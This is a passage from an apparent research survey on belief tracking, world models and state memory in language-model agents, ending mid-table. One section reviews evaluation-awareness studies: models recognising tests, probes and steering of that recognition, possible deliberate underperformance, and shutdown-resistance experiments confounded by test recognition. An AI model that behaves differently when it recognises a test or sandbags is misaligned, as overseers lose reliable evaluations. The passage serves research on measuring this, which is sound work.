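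A probe can detect a prompt's format instead of the property it was meant to detect. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and casual user requests as examples of ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, and then had another model rewrite casual requests in the format of benchmark questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. When the training data included both formats for both kinds of prompt, this error rate fell to 7.2%. The retrained probe may still have relied on something other than whether a prompt was a test, because the casual test prompts all came from a single dialogue dataset that it could have learned to recognise. Training the original probe on random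 labels as a control would not have revealed its reliance on format, because that control checks for memorisation and the activations really do encode format.

An untrained network is another useful baseline. A transformer with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, and a probe may recover a simple count from the mixture. If a belief probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence that the model learned to track beliefs.

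### Intervening on activations

The grid experiment by Luo's group showed that a network may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) combined both methods in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction in the residual stream. In each of six open models, this direction separated benchmark prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it barely predicted whether a model would say that it was being tested, with a rank correlation below 0.19. For four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. Yet when they pushed the activations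 towards the "evaluator" end, the models talked more about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

An intervention can reveal an influence that correlations miss, but it can also produce behaviour that the network would not show on its own. For example, adding a direction derived from prompts that mention an evaluator to a model's activations may simply make the model more likely to bring up evaluators. Strong interventions can break the model altogether, as when Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. A good experiment therefore also tests random directions of the same length and checks that the model's other abilities are intact. An intervention that has no effect is also only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, since the network may store it in more than one place.

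### Porting the training method and climbing the ladder

If the finding is that a training method produces some behaviour, the obvious test is to train a language model with that method, as researchers have done with a shutdown training method from gridworld experiments. The trained model should be compared with the original, which may already have shown the behaviour. It should also be compared with a model given the same amount of training with an ordinary reward, and perhaps with one given random rewards, since further training can change a model whatever the reward is. Testing all of these models in held-out environments would then show whether the behaviour appears only in the training tasks.

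Heidari and colleagues applied their measurements to the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. The direction already separated tests from ordinary use in the base version, which had only learned to predict text. Someone who examined only the final version might have concluded that later training created the distinction.

Researchers can also test the finding on a series of agents that are increasingly similar to a large language model. The series could start with a tabular agent, which stores a separate value for every state and action, then move to a deep network that estimates those values, a small transformer trained from scratch, like Esslinger's, and finally a large language model. If the finding holds for one agent but not the next, the cause should be something that changed between them. The last step is hard to interpret because it adds pretraining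 on text, token outputs and often a chain of thought all at once. Researchers can divide it into smaller steps by testing intermediate agents, such as a small transformer that has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning.

### When the model recognises the test

Few people have a practical reason to ask a language model to navigate a five-by-five grid, so a capable model may infer that it is in an experiment.

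*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. Because the models were asked directly, the paper treats these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming they answer honestly. It did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

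Devbunova's result is a reason to distrust probe evidence on this question, though it concerns one fairly small model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and reports that signs of test recognition persist when experimenters rewrite the prompts. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses on an honesty benchmark, even though the activations distinguished tests from ordinary use. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model remarked so often on being tested.

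How much it matters that a language model recognises a test depends on the finding. A model that recognises a test of belief tracking still has to track the belief, so the main risks are that it recalls the answer or deliberately underperforms. Recognition is a more serious problem when the experiment concerns what an agent would choose to do, such as whether it would resist shutdown. In POMDP terms, the hidden state now includes whether the consequences are real. If an agent believes nothing is at stake, neither accepting nor resisting shutdown shows what it would do if it believed otherwise.

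Renaming the task removes one cue, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recall of known benchmarks among the things that lead models to recognise that they are being tested. Experimenters can also present the task as ordinary work and ask the model in a separate conversation whether the transcript looks like a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steers open models towards and away from test awareness while monitoring their performance on safety tasks. If behaviour on a ported task stays the same under such steering, test recognition is less likely to explain the result, though the steering may have missed whatever the model uses to recognise tests.

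### The tiger problem as a warehouse task

Suppose a language model acts as a warehouse clerk. Two crates arrive, and one contains a recalled product. Shipping the good crate earns 30 points, and shipping the recalled one loses 300. A swab deducts 3 points and identifies the recalled crate correctly 85% of the time. After each shipment, two new crates arrive. The prompt states all this, along with the chance that the job ends after each step. That chance replaces the discount factor.

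These payoffs are three times those of the tiger problem, so the best policy is still to swab until the results point to one crate two more times than the other, then ship the other crate. Suppose the results point to north, south and south. A clerk who ships after two matching results in a row would ship the north crate. The oracle swabs again, because south leads by only one result and the belief that it is the south crate is 0.85.

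If the reliability drops to 65%, the oracle waits for a lead of five, which takes about 15 swabs on average. A clerk who had memorised the rule of waiting for a lead of two would use fewer than four swabs on average, ship the right crate 78% of the time, and lose about 44 points per shipment before any deduction for swabs.

If the model's stopping threshold matches the oracle's at both reliabilities, and at several others that don't appear in textbooks, its behaviour responds to evidence as the theory requires. That would justify predicting its choices in other tasks of the same form. It would not show that the network has an internal belief, because the model might apply Bayes' rule in its chain of thought. It would also be weak evidence about a coding agent, which isn't told how reliable its tests are.

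Next, the experimenter probes for the belief. At 85% reliability, the log-odds of the belief, ln(b ÷ (1 − b)), are always 1.73 times the lead, so a probe trained only at that reliability cannot distinguish a belief from a count. The training data have to mix reliabilities, so that a lead of two sometimes corresponds to a belief of 0.97 and sometimes to one of 0.78. If the probe then works at new reliabilities, passes the controls for position and wording, and clearly does better than a probe on an untrained network, the belief is present in the activations, though the model may still not use it when choosing.

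An intervention can test that. The experimenter moves the activations along the probe's direction by 1.73 units of log-odds, the value of one swab at 85% reliability. With a lead of one, the model should then ship, and with no lead it should keep swabbing. At 65% reliability a swab is worth 0.62, so the same push equals almost three swabs, and a model with a lead of three should ship. If the direction encoded a count, the push would equal one swab at either reliability, and the model with a lead of three would keep swabbing.

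Success would be good evidence that, in this task, the model's choices depend on a belief, which is the third premise of the argument for carrying over. However, the push might work through a route the network seldom uses on its own, and the result would apply only to crates. To make the same claim about a coding agent, a researcher would have to find the agent's belief about whether the code is correct and show that changing it alters the agent's decision to run another test.

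## Beliefs and world models inside the network

An optimal agent in a POMDP needs only its belief state from its history. Computing that belief requires a world model, meaning the transition and observation probabilities, which stay the same throughout a task. It also requires an estimate of the current hidden state, which changes with each observation. A language model might know how kitchens work and still lose track of a knife it saw two steps earlier.

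A transformer does not need to store a belief state, since it could in principle recompute everything from its transcript at each step. Some of the clearest evidence that training produces belief states anyway comes from transformers much smaller than any language model in use.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is like a POMDP without actions or rewards: a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. The observer's belief is a row vector η with one probability per state. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. After the observer sees x, the belief becomes

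η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the overall probability of x. This is the Bayes update from the tiger problem with the action left out.

One example from Shai and colleagues endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 cannot tell whether that 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. In both cases the next token has a 50% chance of being 1. The token after that is certain to be 0 following "01" but has a 25% chance of being 0 following "10". A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference and might predict worse one step later. This is why Shai and colleagues expected next-token training to produce beliefs about the hidden state, which determine predictions about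 the entire future.

Their main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The correct beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, which a network is unlikely to reproduce by accident. They ran every possible input sequence through the trained transformer and recorded the 64-dimensional residual-stream vector a after the last layer. They then computed the correct belief b for each input and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, although the transformer had never seen the hidden states.

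A regression from 64 numbers to a triangle could produce the fractal by overfitting, so they ran several controls. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, different beliefs also give different next-token predictions, so a network that stored only those predictions could look as if it stored beliefs. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 possible belief states give the same next-token prediction, so it can distinguish the two cases. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect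 fit) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

However, the regression could recover these beliefs only from the activations of all layers joined together, not from any single layer. That makes sense for the last layer, which only has to produce the next token. Needing all the layers also weakens the evidence a little, because the joined activations give the regression more numbers to fit with, and the shuffling and held-out controls were run on Mess3.

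The experiments show that the network contains this information in a form that a linear map can read. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes it by Bayesian updating. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the bit process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks beliefs.

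### From prediction to action

The network's outputs do not affect these processes. Adding actions to the mathematics is easy, since each action-observation pair can have its own matrix. But a network would then have to learn how its own outputs change the hidden state, which these experiments did not test.

Leaving out reward also matters, because a predictor needs to track whatever affects future tokens, while an agent needs to track whatever affects future reward. Suppose a bug in a program never shows up in any tool output but will annoy the customer. A coding agent rewarded for customer satisfaction would have a reason to keep an estimate of whether the bug is there, but a network trained only to predict the tool output would not.

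Scale is another obstacle. The processes had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. If each of twenty files may or may not contain a bug, there are more than a million combinations, and a full belief state needs a probability for each. The residual stream of a large language model typically has only thousands of dimensions. In some cases the belief can be compressed. If the bugs are independent, for example, twenty probabilities are enough. Shai and colleagues expect language models to compress their beliefs, but leave open what they would discard. For natural text, nobody can compute the correct beliefs to compare with the model's, so the same experiment cannot simply be repeated on a pretrained model.

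There is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on attention, since Shai and colleagues report that follow-up work found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks. The training objective probably matters more, because their argument is about networks that predict as well as possible, and developers train language-model agents further for other purposes. In 2024, *Predicting vs. Acting* reported that models tuned with human feedback to act as assistants were worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. It suggests that this is because tuned models concentrate probability on phrases that structure their own answers. The argument from optimal prediction therefore applies less directly to the tuned model than to its base model. But the result doesn't show that tuning destroys beliefs, because concentrating probability in this way would hurt prediction even if the network's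 picture of the world were intact.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

A different argument starts from an agent's capabilities rather than its training. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query the policy of a sufficiently capable agent can work out the transition probabilities of its environment.

The environment is an MDP without a reward function, and the agent sees the full state. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, based on its goal and the history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include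 several alternative sequences, in which case completing any one of them counts as success.

The competence assumption is a regret bound. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.25 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The experimenter extracts a probability by offering the agent a bet. Suppose each attempt to restart a machine works with unknown probability P. The agent first presses a green or a red button, then tries to restart the machine ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and at most r attempts work, or if it pressed red and more than r work. Its choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

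If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an optimal agent presses red when r is 2 and green when r is 3. It would switch there only if P were between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more restarts would narrow that range. An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. At r = 3 the worse bet wins 35% of the time, which is more than half the better bet's 65%, so an agent with δ = 0.5 is allowed to choose it.

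For any such agent the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the limit on the error is about 0.075. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same limit at n = 901, so even an agent that often fails must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are deep enough. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the permitted error at δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is almost five times P. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem even if its world model leaves out a one-in-a-thousand accident, and that accident may be what a safety engineer wants to know about.

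The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the very next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two actions' chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even approximate transition probabilities from its policy.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee is empty for them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's requirement may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in small worlds.

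### Whether language-model agents meet the assumptions

| Assumption | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the full state | Usually false: unopened files are hidden |
| Every state can be reached from every other | False when actions are irreversible, such as sending an email |
| Transition probabilities never change | Roughly true in a sandbox, false on the web |
| The number of states is finite | True in principle, but there are too many to query one by one |
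| The policy is deterministic | Roughly true at temperature zero, false with ordinary sampling |
| Failure on deep goals is bounded | Hard to check, since the best possible success rate is rarely known |

Treating the transcript as the state removes the problem of hidden files but breaks the proof's assumption that the agent can return to the same state many times, because it can never return to an earlier transcript. If a designer instead treats the files as the state, the agent can return to an earlier state by restoring a backup, but it no longer sees the full state, so neither choice satisfies both assumptions. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in a partially observed environment, so the theorem leaves the question of belief states open.

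The proof needs the regret bound to hold only for a small set of the either-or bets, so the requirement is weaker than it looks. Researchers could recreate the 20-state world in text and offer those bets to a language model. The model would have to learn the transition probabilities by exploring, because if the prompt listed them, recovering them from the model's choices would show only that it can read the prompt and calculate.

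Even where the theorem applies, an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that one can be derived from its choices across many goals. The agent need not use that model when planning, and the model could be spread between the weights and the chain of thought. An agent may also have a better world model than its policy reveals, because it can plan badly even with a good model.

### Belief inertia

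Language models acting in simulated environments, however, sometimes ignore what they observe. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still has to find a knife. The researchers report that ignoring observations in this way is a predominant cause of failed runs.

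To see what such an agent believes, they add a yes-or-no question to its transcript, such as whether the key is in the box. They subtract the network's raw score for "no" from its raw score for "yes", then subtract the same difference measured without the transcript to remove the model's general leaning towards one answer. They flip the sign of the result where the true answer is "no", so that a positive value always means a correct belief.

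Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases in which a trained agent had ignored what it saw. Before the agent acted, its belief was close to zero. After the action, but before the result came back, the belief was strongly wrong. The observation improved it slightly, but on average it stayed wrong. They call this belief inertia, and it occurred both in agents trained on example runs and in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Because they chose only cases in which the agent had ignored its observation, the experiment shows what happens when an agent fails but does not measure how often it fails.

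When the researchers added a description of the true state to the prompt, the beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. The researchers conclude that the failure to update beliefs was the main bottleneck. But the added text may have helped in other ways, since it repeats the crucial fact in plain words just before the decision and may contain facts the agents had not yet seen.

Their remedy has the agent write down what it expected from its last action, compare that with the observation, and then update its written belief. This raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, which received only new instructions, and by 10.4 points for two small Qwen models that they trained to use the format. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek succeeded 49.8% of the time with this method and 46.3% when told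 to reflect repeatedly, although the repeated reflection used slightly more text. According to the paper's formulas, however, the observation is already in the prompt when the agent writes its "expectation", so the agent isn't predicting it in advance.

### Keeping the belief outside the model

Another approach replaces the transcript with a shorter record. In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model keeps a text record of its current stage of progress, the actions it has tried at that stage, the actions available, and a few saved observations. The record contains no probabilities, and the model selects what to keep. An eight-billion-parameter model using this method completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same collection of runs, although it did worse than that model in two of the eight.

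Most of this improvement probably comes from better training data. On ALFWorld, a smaller model trained on the original data with the full transcript succeeded 48.5% of the time. Replacing unhelpful actions in the data with useful ones, while keeping the full transcript, raised the success rate to 84.5%. Switching to the compact record raised it to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read. Jiang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that an agent can do without most of its transcript, but only modest evidence that the full transcript hurt its performance.

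Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, move belief updating from the language model to a separate program that applies Bayes' rule. OpenAI's gpt-4o sees only the resulting probabilities when it chooses an action. In one test, the tiger problem, they compared this setup with two other gpt-4o agents, one given only the latest sound and the other told to maintain a belief in words. Both of these agents opened a door after a single sound in all 40 episodes, and each was right 32 times, for an average return of −12. With the engine, the model listened another 1.45 times on average and was right 38 times, for an average return of about +3.

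The difference may be smaller than it looks. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the engine for a different comparison, the model was right in 21 of 25 episodes and its average return was −9.2. They lacked the budget to test an agent that sees its whole transcript, so the results don't show that an ordinary language-model agent would open the door too soon. On a larger task with 64 hidden states, a simulated attack on a computer network, the agent whose belief was expressed in words had the highest average return, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

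A side experiment in which they made the engine ignore the sounds is more informative about how the model uses a belief. The displayed belief stayed at 50%, and the model listened for 19 of the 20 available steps on average. So gpt-4o can respond sensibly to uncertainty when a program displays it, even though it opened a door immediately when it had to judge the uncertainty itself.

An outside tracker of this kind needs to be given the transition and observation probabilities. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply them. The language model receives a task description, a list of state variables and ten example runs without hidden states, and writes a POMDP as code. A particle filter, which approximates a belief with sampled states, checks how well the code predicts the observations, and the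 language model revises the code. A separate planner then chooses the actions.

On two partly observed gridworlds, this system succeeded 83% and 80% of the time. A language model that chose actions directly from the history scored close to zero on both. The model evidently had useful knowledge of how such worlds work that its actions did not reflect. But without revisions to the first draft of the code, the system succeeded only 8% and 5% of the time. The system also adds a planner, so better belief tracking may account for only part of the gain.

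In a block-stacking task, the method did not reliably learn what the gripper does at the end of a row, because the example runs were consistent with more than one answer. When Six and colleagues sent the same request fifty times, the language model returned a correct model of that task 36% of the time. On the harder versions of Minesweeper, their filter and planner failed even when given the true model, so a correct world model does not guarantee good play.

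### Why a readable belief and poor updating are compatible

The Mess3 experiment trained and tested its transformers on a single process. Their weights could encode its rules, so the transformers only had to infer the current state. A language-model agent in an unfamiliar house has to use its transcript both to learn the layout and to keep track of the knife.

Even when an agent's average error is small, its long runs can fail often. If its belief about the fact that matters is correct at 95% of steps, and errors are independent, a 20-step run has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong belief. A probe would show that this agent's beliefs are highly accurate on average, even though the agent would act on a false belief at some point in most runs.

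Belief inertia could occur even in an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, if it gives new evidence too little weight. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that there is no knife on the table, and the environment reports one. If such a report is 1,000 times more likely when there is a knife than when there isn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a knife to 91%. If the agent treats the report as only 20 times more likely, the probability rises to 17%. The belief moves in the right direction but remains wrong, which is the pattern Wang and colleagues found. Varying the stated reliability of the sensors, as in the warehouse task, would test this explanation.

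The Mess3 regression also uses the network's activations, while the ALFWorld measurement uses the model's answer to a question. The residual stream might encode the knife even when the model answers that there isn't one. Training a linear probe on ordinary ALFWorld runs and applying it to the 100 ignored observations would help show whether this happens. If the probe detects the knife, the model took in the observation but didn't use it in its answer. If it doesn't, the observation may never have changed the model's belief, or the network may have stored the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

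## Memory: keeping track of a hidden state over many steps

An agent can read every observation correctly and still lose track of the world's current state. Suppose a coding agent has a command that flips a setting between on and off, and runs it many times. Its transcript contains every flip, but whether the setting is now on depends on all of them. Nothing here is uncertain, so the correct belief state always gives one state a probability of 1. The difficulty is carrying that state forward, or recomputing it whenever the agent needs it.

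### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network keeps a vector hₜ and updates it at every step from the previous vector and the new input: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). This suits the parity task, which is to determine whether a string has an even number of 1s. The network has to store one bit and flip it at each 1, which works for strings of any length. A transformer uses attention to access earlier tokens instead of carrying a vector forward in this way. It has the same number of layers for ten tokens as for 100,000, so it can't simply apply f once per token.

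*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues from this difference that transformers are poorly suited to partly observed tasks. It begins with regular languages. A regular language is the set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. The automaton reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. For parity, the automaton has the states "even" and "odd", and accepts if it ends in "even".

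Lu and colleagues show how to turn any regular language into a POMDP. The hidden state is the current symbol together with the state of an automaton that recognises the language, and the agent observes only the symbol. Symbols arrive at random until an end marker appears. The agent then answers "accept" or "reject" and receives a reward if it is right. The best policy answers correctly for every string, so an architecture that cannot recognise some regular language cannot solve the POMDP built from it. The argument doesn't show how common such POMDPs are, and Lu and colleagues knew of no existing task with discrete states in the hardest class.

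Their first theorem is about that class. One problem in the class is to work out the final order of five objects after a long series of shuffles. Complexity theorists have shown that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows at most polynomially with the input, there is a length at which no such transformer can solve the derived POMDP. The theorem doesn't specify that length, so it can't by itself explain why a particular model fails after 1,000 shuffles.

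The second theorem applies to parity on strings of unlimited length. With ordinary softmax attention, changing one early symbol in a string of length n changes the transformer's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. But changing any symbol reverses the correct answer in parity. If the agent's output varies smoothly with the final vector, it responds almost identically to the two strings once n is large. Lu and colleagues note an exception for agents that always take the highest-scoring action, because they can act on an arbitrarily small difference. This exception covers a language model at temperature zero, but not one that samples its tokens.

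They also trained three kinds of network from scratch with reinforcement learning: a GPT-style transformer, a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) and a simplified linear recurrent network. On eight simulated robot tasks in which the agent saw only positions or only velocities, the average scores were 88.2 for the linear recurrent network, 74.6 for the LSTM and 39.3 for the transformer. The three did about equally well when the agent saw everything. But in tasks that only required remembering an early cue, the transformer clearly beat the LSTM. Attention is good at finding an old observation, which is different from repeatedly updating a state. This may be why Esslinger's transformers, described earlier, did better than recurrent networks on memory tasks.

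### Shortcuts

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a transformer can simulate T sequential steps of an automaton with far fewer than T layers. One way is to merge neighbouring steps in pairs. Any two successive shuffles of five objects amount to a single shuffle, so ten rounds of merging reduce 1,024 shuffles to one. For some automata, a fixed number of layers is enough however large T is. To compute parity, for example, attention can average the symbols to find the proportion of 1s, and later layers can work out whether the count is even. Transformers trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts of this kind.

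A shortcut may work only at the lengths used in training. A network trained on strings of up to 32 symbols has only had to classify the counts from 0 to 32 as even or odd, and its training does not determine what it does with a count of 33.

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sort state tracking into four levels, which they illustrate with variables in a program. At the first level, a variable gets a value once and keeps it. At the second, it can receive new values. At the third, its new value depends on its old one, as in x = x + 5, and at the fourth, variables can swap values. Parity is at the third level and shuffling five objects is at the fourth. Assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, they prove that one idealised transformer can solve every problem up to the third level, at any length, and none at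 the fourth. Lu's result on parity doesn't apply to this transformer because its attention selects only the highest-scoring positions instead of spreading weight over all of them.

Training gave weaker results than the theory allows. Petty and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. These models learned the first two levels at those lengths but got worse on longer sequences, and they never fully learned the fourth level. Networks with recurrent layers handled the first three levels at up to 64,000 assignments. But recurrence didn't help much after ordinary pretraining on text. A seven-billion-parameter transformer and a counterpart that mixes attention with recurrent layers both performed at chance on the fourth level at every length.

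Code is a natural source of training data for state tracking, since programs constantly update variables. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned shuffling tasks into traces of a running program that occasionally prints its variables. Suitable linear recurrent networks learned to track the state from these traces, but transformers still failed. When some of the actions were hidden, linear recurrent networks could do worse than non-linear ones. Language-model agents often can't see every action either, because other programs and people also change the files the agents work on.

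### Chain of thought as outside memory

These limits apply to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes a chain of thought makes one pass per token, and each pass takes the earlier tokens as input. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the model can write "odd, odd, even, odd". To produce each word, it needs only the previous word and the next symbol, however long the string is. The text thus stores the state, as the vector does in a recurrent network.

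Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number grows only logarithmically, the transformer gains little. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the five-object shuffle as an example, in which the chain of thought records the combined effect of the shuffles so far. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still treats this as the standard account and describes transformers with a chain of thought as strictly more powerful than those without one.

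So Lu's theorems don't apply to a reasoning model, because they assume a fixed depth and that assumption no longer holds. The replacement results concern what some setting of the weights could compute. They don't show that training will find those weights, or that a model will write down the state when it needs to. An agent trained only on whether it succeeds also has to discover that the state is worth tracking.

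### Does reward teach an agent the state?

In *When Does Reward Teach State*, Allchin (2026) studied that problem with small agents and then with language models. Each task is an automaton that the agent only partly controls. At every step, a symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol with probability p, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees all the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Allchin points out that this is not belief tracking under uncertainty, because the symbols completely determine the state.

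The oracle comes from working backwards. Let V(q, r) be the best possible chance of success from state q with r steps left, and let δ(q, a) be the state that follows q after symbol a:

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = p × maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) × meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

In parity with p = 0.5, "even" is worth 1 and "odd" is worth 0 when no steps are left. With one step left, an agent that controls the step can always finish on "even", while a random symbol does so half the time, so both states are worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With two or more steps left, every symbol leads to a state worth 0.75, so the value stays at 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the oracle's, so an agent that has learned nothing and plays randomly scores 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67, which may look fairly competent.

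The calculation also shows why parity is hard to learn. Under perfect play, none of the agent's choices before the last step affect its chance of success, but at the last step it has to know the parity of everything that came before.

### What the small agents learned

Most of the small agents were recurrent networks with about 63,000 parameters. When Allchin trained one directly to identify the state, it did so perfectly, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. The network can therefore represent the state, so a recurrent agent that failed to track it had failed to learn how. A plain transformer trained the same way on parity scored 0.54 on the longer sequences, close to guessing.

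To test whether training on reward had taught the agents to track the state, he trained linear probes on their activations and compared the probes' accuracy with that of always guessing the most common state. With A2C, a fairly weak reinforcement learning method, agents scored 0.66 on parity and the probes beat this baseline by only 0.01. With PPO, a stronger method, the score rose to about 0.8 and the probes' advantage to between 0.13 and 0.20, where the maximum was about 0.46. The other main tasks were counters, in which the symbols spell out a binary number and the state is its remainder after division by k. Five times more training raised A2C's score from 0.51 to 0.95 on the counter with k = 3 but did not improve its score on parity.

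Larger counters were harder, and PPO's score fell from 0.94 with k = 3 to 0.46 with k = 11. Allchin traces such failures to a property he calls permutation structure, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity and the counters with odd k have this property. An automaton that only checks whether the last symbol was 0 lacks it, and an agent can track its state by looking at recent symbols. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained agents on each. In 86 of the 103 with permutation structure, the probe recovered less than half of what it could have, compared with 20 of the 50 without it.

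Allchin explains that if any later symbol in parity is random, the final state is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent did earlier, so the reward contains no information about the early action. If the agent controls half the steps, the chance that it controls all of the next ten is about 0.001. This analysis assumes that the agent's later actions ignore what has happened since the early action, which is roughly true of an untrained agent. An agent that reacts to later symbols can avoid the problem, and he doesn't claim that the bound makes learning impossible.

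The agents seldom earned high reward without learning the state, which is the mismatch that worries people most. They scored 0.85 or more on only two of the 106 automata whose state they failed to learn. An agent could also score poorly when the probe read its state well, as on a task where the string had to end in 1000 and the agent scored only 0.41.

Seeing the state occasionally helped much. On the counter with k = 5, Allchin added an extra symbol at each step that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. The score was 0.90 with this signal and either 0.50 or 0.72 without it, depending on the set of training runs. A coding agent gets similar information whenever it lists a directory or runs a test, so a task that reveals the state only through the final reward may be much harder than the tasks a coding agent usually faces.

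### The port to language models

Allchin then rewrote the environment as text for Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024. He replaced the symbols with arbitrary words to guard against recall, and left the automaton's rule out of the prompt. At each step under its control, the model answered with a single token and no chain of thought, so if the model tracked the state, the state had to be in its activations.

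Before any further training, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter model already picked out the state of the k = 5 counter with an accuracy of 0.61 on sequences of 8 steps, against 0.20 for guessing. For parity it reached 0.75 against 0.50. At 24 steps the accuracy on the counter was close to chance. He then fine-tuned models of four sizes to predict the state and measured how much of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy they closed:

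| Counter | Model size | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| k = 3 | 14B | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| k = 5 | 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| k = 5 | 14B | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| k = 7 | 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
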